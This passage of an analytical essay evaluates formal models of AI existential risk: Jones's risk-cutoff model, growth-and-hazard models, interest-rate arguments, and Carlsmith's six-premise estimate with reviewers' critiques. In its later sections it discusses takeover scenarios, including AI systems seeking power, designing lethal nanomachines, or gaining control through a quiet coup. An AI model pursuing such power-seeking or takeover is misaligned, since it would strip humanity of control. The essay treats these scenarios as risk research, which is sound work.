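The paper lists other omissions that could make the cutoffs too high. Society might be able to wait until AI is safer, or spend money to make it safer, and Jones modeled such spending in a later paper. The formula also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

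### An extension, and an error in it

Houlden's post is a small test of the claim that other people can check and improve explicit work. In Jones's simple model, AI is the only source of growth, so consumption stops growing when the AI is switched off. Houlden first changes this assumption, which is easy to overlook, by letting consumption grow at 2% a year without AI. He also spreads the risk over time. The biggest change is in the case with nearly log utility, where the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer switches the AI on. The effect is modest when AI brings very fast growth, because people then become so rich that ordinary growth afterward adds little.

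Houlden also uses the model to study a six-month pause. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and the pause would cut that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause postpones the gains from growth, so it reduces welfare in most of the cases Houlden tried. It helps only when curvature is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it reduces welfare, the losses are around 0.4%.

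In the last exercise, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. Houlden concluded that pausing at all was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025, sixteen months after publishing the post, Houlden added a correction saying that the code behind the table of best pauses had found local instead of global optima. A program that searches by small steps can settle on a pause that is better than slightly shorter or longer ones but worse than a much longer one. This is a particular danger here because a long pause can be worthwhile even when a short one does more harm than good. Houlden posted new code, which found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

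The correction supports the case for explicit models, because the mistake had a definite location and Houlden could fix it without reopening the rest of the argument. If an informal essay had underrated long pauses, the error would have been harder to pinpoint. But readers could not tell from the equations that the code was searching badly, and for more than a year the table understated the case for pausing. Houlden left the original table in place under the notice, so a reader who skips to the results can still be misled.

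Other readers made mistakes they could have caught without running code. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* credits Jones with finding that societies with lower discount rates accept more AI risk, but he finds this only when AI reduces mortality, and finds the opposite when it doesn't. The post also justifies setting today's population to 1 in its logarithmic version by wrongly claiming that shifting the utility function makes no difference. The shift matters because the utility of extinction is fixed at zero, so counting people in millions instead of billions would change the cutoff.

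One commenter on the post thought the analysis looked sound and said they had become slightly more comfortable with AI risk. They found the equations tricky to follow and asked for an intuitive explanation of the claim about discount rates.

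## Theory: which conclusions survive when the model changes

A conclusion can hold for every parameter value a modeler tries and still depend on the form of one equation. Modelers check for this with robustness analysis, in which they rebuild the model on different assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds.

The biologist Richard Levins made the case for the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't tell whether a surprising result comes from nature or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

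Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in a 1993 critique that false models can agree because they share an error. If a biologist knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But usually all of them are false, and their agreement may reflect only what they have in common.

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defend a more modest use of the method. Economists make some assumptions because they think these describe the main cause, and others just to make the algebra solvable. For example, Krugman's model of why industry clusters in certain regions used a convenient formula for transport costs. Other economists used a different formula and still got clusters, so the result did not depend on Krugman's. But this doesn't show that the supposed cause operates in the real world. For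 that, economists need evidence, such as where factories are. People who model extinction have very little such evidence, so they have more reason to worry about errors that all their models share.

### Does faster growth make extinction more likely?

*Existential Risk and Growth* is a useful test case because its authors have rebuilt the model several times. In the first draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) described an economy that makes consumption goods and safety goods, with this yearly hazard:

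δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is total consumption, H is the total supply of safety goods such as laboratory protection, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the hazard. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − β), so the hazard doubles if ε is 2 and β is 1, and halves if ε is 1 and β is 2. If society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, growth therefore steadily raises the hazard when ε is larger than β and steadily lowers it when β is larger.

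Aschenbrenner then let the share change. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they get richer, so they move workers and scientists into safety. If ε is moderately larger than β, the risk can rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries develop. If ε is much larger, catastrophe may be unavoidable. Aschenbrenner (2020) concluded that faster growth during the dangerous period raises risk at first but improves humanity's chance of survival in the long run.

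Readers soon questioned the hazard equation. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the draft, a commenter brought up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball destroys civilization. Drawing faster means reaching a black ball sooner, but it doesn't raise the chance of eventually drawing one. *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, relays his objection that the model makes consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends the model on the grounds that a civilization can know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any.

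The economist Philip Trammell joined the project, and he and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced most of the model. They made the hazard depend on technology and separated two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being at a given level of technology, such as living with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from moving between levels, such as running an experiment for the first time.

The argument about state risk relies on almost no economics. The total risk is the yearly hazard at each level of technology times the years spent there, summed over all levels. If society moves through every level twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one, so the total halves. This holds even if the next level is more dangerous than the current one, because society was going to reach that level anyway. But if the hazard never falls quickly enough at higher levels, the total is infinite, and a temporary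 speedup can't prevent catastrophe. And if society stops advancing for good, the hazard stays above zero forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, as in the urn, developing technologies faster doesn't change the total transition risk. But if developing them at the same time is more dangerous than developing them one after another, going faster increases that risk.

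### An example with both kinds of risk

Suppose a dangerous stage of development consists of L steps, and society takes g steps a year, so the stage lasts L/g years. Each year carries a risk of a from existing technology and a risk of bg² from the new steps. The square makes rushing disproportionately dangerous, as it would be if hurried teams skipped their tests. Over the whole stage:

Sum of yearly risks = (L/g) × (a + bg²) = L × (a/g + bg)

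The a/g part falls as society speeds up, while the bg part rises. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at g = √(a/b). With 100 steps, a at 0.1% and b at 0.025%, all invented, the results are:

| Steps per year | Years in the stage | Yearly risk | Sum of yearly risks | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.11% | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.125% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
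| 4 | 25 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.7% | 21.3% | 19.1% |

The best speed here is two steps a year, so a society taking eight should slow down and one taking half a step should speed up. The best speed is above zero whenever a is above zero. This structural result rules out only stopping forever. Whether AI companies are moving too fast today depends on the values of a and b, which nobody has measured. For example, if a, the existing risk, were a hundredth as large, the best speed would be a tenth as high.

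The conclusion also depends on the exponent. If the risk from new steps were bg instead of bg², the sum would be L × (a/g + b), and going faster would always be safer. Two people could therefore agree about every existing danger and still disagree about a pause, because only one of them thinks the risk from new steps grows more than proportionally with speed.

The example also assumes that people care about getting through the whole stage. Somebody who cares only about the next fifty years would prefer to stop completely, since the chance of catastrophe over that time would be 4.9% (0.1% a year), compared with 9.5% at the speed that is best over the whole stage. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Many people would expect slowing down to appeal mainly to those who care about the distant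 future.

### What changed between the versions

| Version | What the hazard depends on | Effect of faster growth on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | Total consumption and total safety goods | Lowers it in the long run if ε is moderately larger than β |
| 2024 | Technology and safety policy, with a separate section on the speed of progress | Lowers state risk or leaves it unchanged, but can raise or lower transition risk |
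| December 2025 | Existing technology and the rate of experimentation | Lowers it up to some speed, which is typically above zero |

In an earlier 2024 abstract, Aschenbrenner and Trammell wrote that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. Their revised abstract limits the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology equally, and makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and risks that come directly from moving faster. In December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restated the result, arguing that the speed that minimizes risk "may easily be high".

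The 2024 paper also revives the idea that richer societies spend more on safety. In this version, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard. Technology alone always makes the world more dangerous, but if γ is above 1, the planner eventually gives up enough consumption for the hazard to fall toward zero, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain, and below 1, faster growth can bring it forward.

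In the paper's simulation, where γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points, so the benefit of ten years' progress is small even where the model favors speed.

The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety for about the next 25 years. In Jones's later model, which has its own invented inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the delay potentially unappealing, and show that a small change to the hazard equation would make the planner start earlier without affecting the long-run curve.

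With a good planner, faster growth can even reduce risk when the risk is transitional. The paper finds that, under standard estimates of γ, a brief acceleration lowers total risk once society is already giving up consumption for safety. But in its equation, one safety measure protects against every experiment running at the time. This is reasonable for testing wastewater to detect outbreaks, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

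The paper gives a counterexample to its main result. Suppose safety improves with time regardless of technology, so that the hazard after t years is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like √(1 + t), the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Someone who thinks that AI safety research takes a certain number of years, and that faster AI progress won't shorten them, should find this example more relevant than the main model. A participant in the 2019 forum discussion had already made a similar argument that slower growth leaves more time to work out how to build AI safely.

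The slides set out what a person would have to believe to prefer faster AI development purely for the sake of long-term safety:

- AI will speed up technology across the board, so slowing AI slows everything.
- The danger comes mostly from the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will balance consumption and safety optimally.

This is a good list of cruxes, and a critic can dispute any item on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe, which contradicts the last belief. They also say the argument has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI.

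At least one reader overlooked the conditions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the 2025 paper's statement that faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard is "strictly convex" in the rate of experimentation, which is the bg² case above. Yet it also tells executives that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions" and that risk is "outrun". In the example above, slower is safer at any speed over two steps a year. The equations made the condition precise, but the blogger also used them as "a rigorous backbone" for an existing view.

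### What reviewers kept from the 2020 paper

Before the 2024 rewrite, two reviewers on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them Alex Holness-Tofts, sorted the 2020 paper's conclusions by how well they would survive reasonable changes to the model. Trammell, who had supervised the paper, gave them input. They considered four conclusions robust:

- When people become better off, they care more about protecting their future relative to consuming more now, so society's optimal spending on safety rises.
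- If growth is inevitable and always pushes risk in the same direction, but nobody knows which, people might as well speed it up. If growth always makes things worse, humanity is doomed anyway.
- Adjusting the share of resources spent on safety, instead of keeping it fixed, can make a large difference to the risk.
- A temporary period of high danger can arise in a simple model, without a long list of special claims about future inventions.

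The reviewers thought that most of the other conclusions depended on the hazard equation. The exponents ε and β could change as technology matures, or society could switch to safer products, so someone who measured the exponents today might wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. The reviewers said that the conclusions that depend on this equation should move an undecided reader "a bit, but not much". They were only slightly more confident that faster growth lowers long-run risk, and the later versions added conditions to that claim.

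The conclusions about adjusting safety spending and about a temporary period of danger are claims that something can happen. One consistent model is enough to establish such claims, so they were never likely to fail. They are useful against the objection that a period of danger followed by safety makes no sense, much as the poverty trap model was useful against economists who thought poverty traps made no sense. But they don't show whether the world is in such a period. The conclusion about speeding up growth depends on a condition that is hard to accept, because in the paper's own curve growth raises risk at first and lowers it later.

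One objection in the comments applies to both the 2020 paper and the 2024 one. Both treat safety policy as the choice of a single planner acting for everybody. Such a planner would never pay for nuclear weapons to use in a war, so the same approach would predict a world without nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous technology partly because they fear falling behind their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. The models differ in their hazard equation, source of growth and number of sectors, but they all assume a single planner, which is the sort of shared error that Orzack and Sober had in mind.

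### Why a higher risk may not make prevention more valuable

Many people who expect a catastrophe this century also think that preventing one is astronomically valuable, because of all the future generations who would otherwise never live. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these beliefs conflict. He starts with a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged:

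- If humanity survives this century, it can expect centuries worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which adds up to v/r.
- The action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
- The value of the action is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterward, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose a century of human life is worth v. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 5v if humanity survives this century, and halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to its chance of surviving. At 2%, the future is worth 50v, but halving the risk adds only 1 point. The gain in both cases is 0.5v, the value of half a century of human life.

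Many people would not guess this structural result, and Thorstad tests it by changing the model. If value grows linearly from century to century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 5v when it is 2%. Under this assumption, greater pessimism about risk lowers the value of prevention. If every century instead has the same value, but the action removes a tenth of the risk in every century, the action is still worth only five-ninths of v at 20% risk.

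The main objection to this result is that it fails under one further change to the model. Many pessimists think that the risk is high now but will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century after that. If humanity survives this century, its future is then worth 1,000v, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20v instead of 0.1v. The value of that reduction falls to about 8v if the dangerous period lasts five centuries, and to about 0.4v if it lasts twenty.

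Thorstad accepts this and replies that people have given little evidence that the risk will fall so far. But somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that safety arrives next century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays constant, should still value the action at about 2.1v, roughly twenty times its value under constant risk alone. The optimistic scenario can dominate the average even if it is unlikely. The model therefore shifts the disagreement to the better question of how likely the risk is to become very low and stay there.

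Even with constant risk, the value of prevention isn't small. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of v, or about a year of life for everyone on Earth. Jones could justify a lot of spending on AI safety without counting future generations.

### What interest rates should reveal

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise when investors expect AI to transform the world, whether they expect a boom or extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or don't expect to survive, so borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should appear even in US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

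The standard derivation compares a dollar spent today with a dollar saved:

- Spending a little more today gives a benefit of c^(−γ) per dollar, where c is consumption now.
- Saving the dollar for a year at interest rate r gives (1 + r) dollars to spend. They are worth less if the saver is impatient (at rate ρ), might die in a catastrophe (at rate δ), or will be richer (by growth g).
- People are content with their saving when the two options are equally good, which works out at approximately r = ρ + δ + γg.

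If impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if everyone expects 10% growth, but also if they expect 2% growth and an 8% yearly risk of extinction, so an 11% rate could reflect either expectation. If people expected either the faster growth or the extinction risk to begin in twenty years, the rate on a 30-year loan would average about 5.7%.

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The model can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

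Unlike most results about AI catastrophe, this one predicts something people can observe today. But the prediction depends on treating the economy as one typical saver. The g in the formula is growth in that saver's consumption. If AI takes over most work, wage earners may expect to get poorer while the economy booms, and so want safe savings. A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models people who differ from one another. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca advises caution about inferring AI forecasts from bond yields.

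Other objections concern what people want from money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the complaint that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings new goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for aging, a dollar might be worth more in the future than now, so people would save to buy them. People may also plan only for the futures in which they survive, since savings are useless in the others. A saver who does this drops δ from the formula, so expecting extinction no longer raises interest rates.

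The claim that expectations of AI raise interest rates fails under the ordinary assumption that savers differ from one another. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against an approaching AI boom than the original formula implies.

### Do two similar models confirm each other?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026; first released in 2025) ask a question close to Jones's: how much risk of extinction would a planner accept in exchange for an AI boom? They explain the boom differently. Once machines can do all essential work, the economy grows as fast as people or machines can add computers and robots, a rate they put at 20% to 30% a year based on the history of computing. This requires AI to take over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would hold growth back. Jones's risk cutoffs are for a single gamble at adoption, while Growiec and Prettner allow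 extinction to come later, for example because an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them as circumstances change.

Despite these differences, both papers find that a planner would accept little risk for the sake of consumption when γ is above 1. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner may refuse to develop the AI at all if the risk cannot be eliminated. They find that only utility without an upper limit changes this result.

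The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the result, as in Jones's model, follows from the upper limit that a γ above 1 puts on utility. Allowing extinction to come later adds a danger but doesn't raise that limit. The argument doesn't depend on anything about robots, computers or AI goals.

In the terms of Kuorikoski and his coauthors, the second paper shows that Jones's result doesn't depend on how he modeled growth. It doesn't test the assumption that produces the result, because both papers use the same family of utility functions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use that family when they find that humanity can survive only if γ is above 1, so an error in it would affect all three papers. The studies of how people value their lives, some of which imply a γ below 1, are therefore more relevant than another growth model would be.

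Growiec and Prettner's basic welfare formula also includes consumption and whether humanity survives, but not how long each person lives. Jones's planner accepted far more risk once AI also lowered mortality, so γ above 1 does not guarantee caution. A more informative test would add longer lives to Growiec and Prettner's model, or rerun both models with a different family of utility functions.

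## Estimates that break the case for AI catastrophe into steps

The best-known stepwise estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

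| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
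| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could survive one. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for routes to catastrophe that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

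He gives reasons for each number, so a reader can dispute one without rejecting the others. For example, he puts only 40% on the third premise partly because developers can test a system and limit what it can do, even though they don't directly choose its goals. He puts 40% on the fifth because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the end of human control.

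But some of Carlsmith's reasons aren't in any row. He suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knows that most of the people he talks to about AI are worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but readers can't tell how much either one changed them.

The product is also unstable. Raising every probability by ten points (and the last to 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering every one by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

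### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to give their own estimates for the report. Its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for "a loose sense" of how they regarded each claim. Their overall estimates included 0.00002% from David Thorstad, 0.4% from Ben Garfinkel and 77% from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's estimate.

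In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he uses a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, which makes it easy to see where the two men differ:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
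| The dangerous ones take enough power to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| **All three** | **4.6%** | **77%** | **17** |

If Carlsmith adopted Soares's answer on timing alone, his estimate would rise only to 6%. Adopting Soares's answer to the last premise instead would raise it to about 22%. So the two disagree mostly about what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system.

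Their written exchange shows why. Soares expects that an AI could design nanomachines that kill everyone at once, and that the main obstacle is how well it can think. He expects this ability to arrive abruptly, because understanding 90% of how a nanomachine works doesn't produce 90% of its effect. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually start out poor and improve, as airplanes did, and that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking.

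This is decent evidence that a shared model helps people find cruxes. Comparing the numbers showed which premise to examine, though it took several pages of prose to find the underlying disagreement. Part of the gap may also come from definitions, since Soares says he is thinking of a somewhat different class of AI from the one Carlsmith defined.

### Do long chains make catastrophe look unlikely?

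Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many conditions for an event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the event is unlikely. The result can be too low for three reasons.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who writes 80% whenever they feel fairly confident will get 51% from a chain of three steps and 26% from six. One forum commenter pointed out that anybody can lengthen a chain with trivial conditions, such as the universe not ending first. If people are too modest to give each of these more than 99%, ten of them lower the final estimate by about a tenth.

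People also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance if it's hard and a 10% chance if it's easy. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But somebody who learns that the first step has happened should become 90% sure that AI is hard to control, which makes the second step 82% likely. If the second happens too, the third is 89% likely. The correct answer is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%, almost three times as high.

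Finally, a single chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and that many things must go right to avoid it. If survival needed six things to go right, and each had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%. An optimist can object that this argument leaves out other routes to survival, because humanity has often survived dangers without meeting anyone's list of conditions.

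Carlsmith had anticipated these objections. He accepts that his product is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. But he replies that compressing an argument can hide how many things it requires, that a possible bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some events do have many conditions. He also recalculated the risk with three premises, and again with the premises reversed to describe humanity avoiding catastrophe, and got about 5% each time.

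The reply's logic is right, since multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct answer if the probabilities are correct. The recalculation is weaker evidence, because Carlsmith was used to the six premises and was trying to make his answers consistent, so he was very unlikely to find a large discrepancy. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be a better test. Soares's experience suggests that shortening the chain doesn't fully solve the problem. He used just three premises and still thought his 77% was a bit too low, probably because he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

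### Replacing each number with a range

A health economist who posts as Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote an essay that tried to improve the estimate by including uncertainty about each step. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the version on Open Philanthropy's site, puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

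Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps based on Carlsmith's but assuming that somebody invents the AI. Multiplying a typical answer for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing a random respondent's answer for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in around 5% of them.

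A two-step chain shows how this happens. Suppose each step has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with equal probability. The four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are fairly safe, because one low probability is enough to make the product small, and the fourth accounts for 81% of the total risk.

Commenters objected to Bates's 1.6% because it is a geometric mean of the odds, and somebody who has to bet, or to decide how much to spend on prevention, needs the ordinary average. In the two-step example, the ordinary average of the four risks is 25%, which is how often catastrophe would happen, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 12.5%. In the survey data, the ordinary average was about 9.7%. Calculating it required no simulation, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent.

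Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no aliens. The spread does change the answer there, because Sandberg and his coauthors wanted the probability that the number of alien civilizations is zero. If a coin toss decides whether the galaxy has ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that humanity is alone. Bates instead wanted the probability of a single event, which depends only on the average.

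Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, and compared AI to a house that might have faulty wiring. A buyer who thinks the risk of fire is 10% a year might just buy insurance. A buyer who learns that the risk is 50% in houses wired by one electrician and 1% in all others should find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

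It is less clear that the survey describes such worlds. One respondent may write 50% because they think AI control depends on luck, and another because they think it is either very easy or hopeless. Only the second has described two kinds of world, but the simulation treats both answers alike. It also combines one person's optimistic answer about one step with another's pessimistic answer about the next, although many people are optimistic or pessimistic throughout. When Bates removed extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

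The finding that most worlds are safe also depends on whether the chain lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. If survival needs two things to go right, each with a 10% or 90% chance, three of the four worlds have a catastrophe risk above 90%. The finding therefore comes from multiplying uncertain numbers, and isn't the kind of surprising structural result that supporters of modeling hope for.

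A more useful but less noticed result of the survey is that the 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert differed from the rest mainly on whether people could contain or correct a misbehaving AI. They put the chance that people would fail at about 75%, while the rest put it at about 50%. Soares and Carlsmith also differed most about what happens after deployment.

### Letting safety research finish first

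Froolow's other essay changes the structure of Carlsmith's argument rather than the numbers. In Carlsmith's version, each premise either holds or fails with some probability, and the only date is the 2070 deadline. Froolow instead models a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war, in which whichever happens first prevents the others.

The survey respondents' median date for catastrophe was in the mid-2050s, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of them, however, expected alignment to be solved first. Anyone who used only the medians would overlook that possibility and conclude that the solution comes too late.

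Suppose the other steps give a 10% risk of a catastrophe, which is equally likely to come in 2050, 2055 or 2060 unless a solution arrives first. The solution is equally likely to arrive in 2045, 2061 or 2075. Its median date is six years after the catastrophe's, but it still arrives first in a third of the combinations, so the risk falls to 6.7%. In Froolow's full model, the risk from out-of-control AI fell by about the same proportion, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

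Some of this reduction does not make the world safer. Froolow acknowledges that in some of the simulated races, AI would have destroyed humanity if a different disaster had not happened first. Froolow also assumes that a solution arrives all at once and ends the danger permanently.

A more serious problem is that the model may count the chance of a timely solution twice. Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems would be much harder to build already allowed for decades of research before anyone could build them. If survey respondents made the same allowance, their answers already include the chance that a solution arrives in time, and modeling that race separately subtracts it again. The essay is right that dates matter and that Carlsmith's structure doesn't show them. But without knowing what the respondents had in mind, nobody can tell whether the one-third cut makes the estimate more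 accurate.

### An ambiguity in the third and fourth premises

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began by diagramming the arguments about AI, with arrows showing which claims bear on which others. In 2023 its members published a quantitative version built around Carlsmith's six premises. A user can enter a probability for each premise or select those given by Carlsmith's reviewers. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers. The fitted distribution implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%.

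The MTAIR team used the model to check Froolow's argument. As they increased the uncertainty around Carlsmith's numbers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the drop in risk was an illusion.

They also added a separate part for general reasons to distrust such arguments, including the poor record of earlier predictions of doom. The user chooses how much weight to give these reasons. Carlsmith had blended similar doubts into his six probabilities, so the new model makes this judgment explicit, but it provides no evidence about the right weight. Participants in a workshop on the model thought the general reasons should count as much as the detailed argument, which was more than the default setting gave them.

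The workshop's most useful discovery was a problem with the wording of Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. The participants took this to mean that at least one dangerous system will exist somewhere. That reading leaves open whether careful developers will also have safe systems, which could help defend against the dangerous ones. The likelihood of the fourth premise, that dangerous systems will do $1 trillion of damage, depends heavily on whether such defenders exist.

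Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people agree that the chance of such damage is 90% without safe AI systems to help and 40% with them. If one person pictures a world without safe systems and the other a world with them, the first will write down 90% and the second 40%. Their final estimates will differ by a factor of more than two, although they agree about everything they have considered. The correct entry is an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely safe systems are to be available, but Carlsmith's premises don't include that probability. Several participants proposed splitting the third premise into separate questions about whether developers will build dangerous systems and how hard safe ones are to build.

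They found a similar difficulty with the $1 trillion threshold. An AI that gained control legally, or through a quiet coup, might not do that much visible damage first. It was also unclear whether money spent on defense should count toward the total.

This is a strong example of a formal model exposing a hidden assumption, because the participants could say which premise contained the problem and how to repair it. It also casts some doubt on the earlier numbers. Carlsmith had warned that his premises were imprecise enough that two people might interpret them differently, but his reviewers had already assigned probabilities to them. A table of those probabilities can't show what scenario each reviewer had in mind.

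### Whether anyone's estimate changed

Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled within about a year, but his note on the change gives no new probabilities for the premises. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't explain the whole increase. If the first premise were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be only 7.9%, and adding the percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe would still leave the total just under 10%. He must also have changed his mind about something else, but readers can't tell what. An explicit model lets readers trace a change of view to an input only if the author publishes the new inputs.

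Multiplying Garfinkel's answers gave 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have expected something closer to 2%. Supporters of modeling promise that it will reveal this kind of discrepancy. But Garfinkel didn't simply accept the lower figure. He thought that the long chain of steps might have biased it downward, even if the argument really does have many conditions. Another reviewer, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, multiplied his own six numbers and said that his real view was more pessimistic than the result, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both men found an inconsistency in their own beliefs, but they couldn't determine from the model whether to correct the individual estimates or the total.

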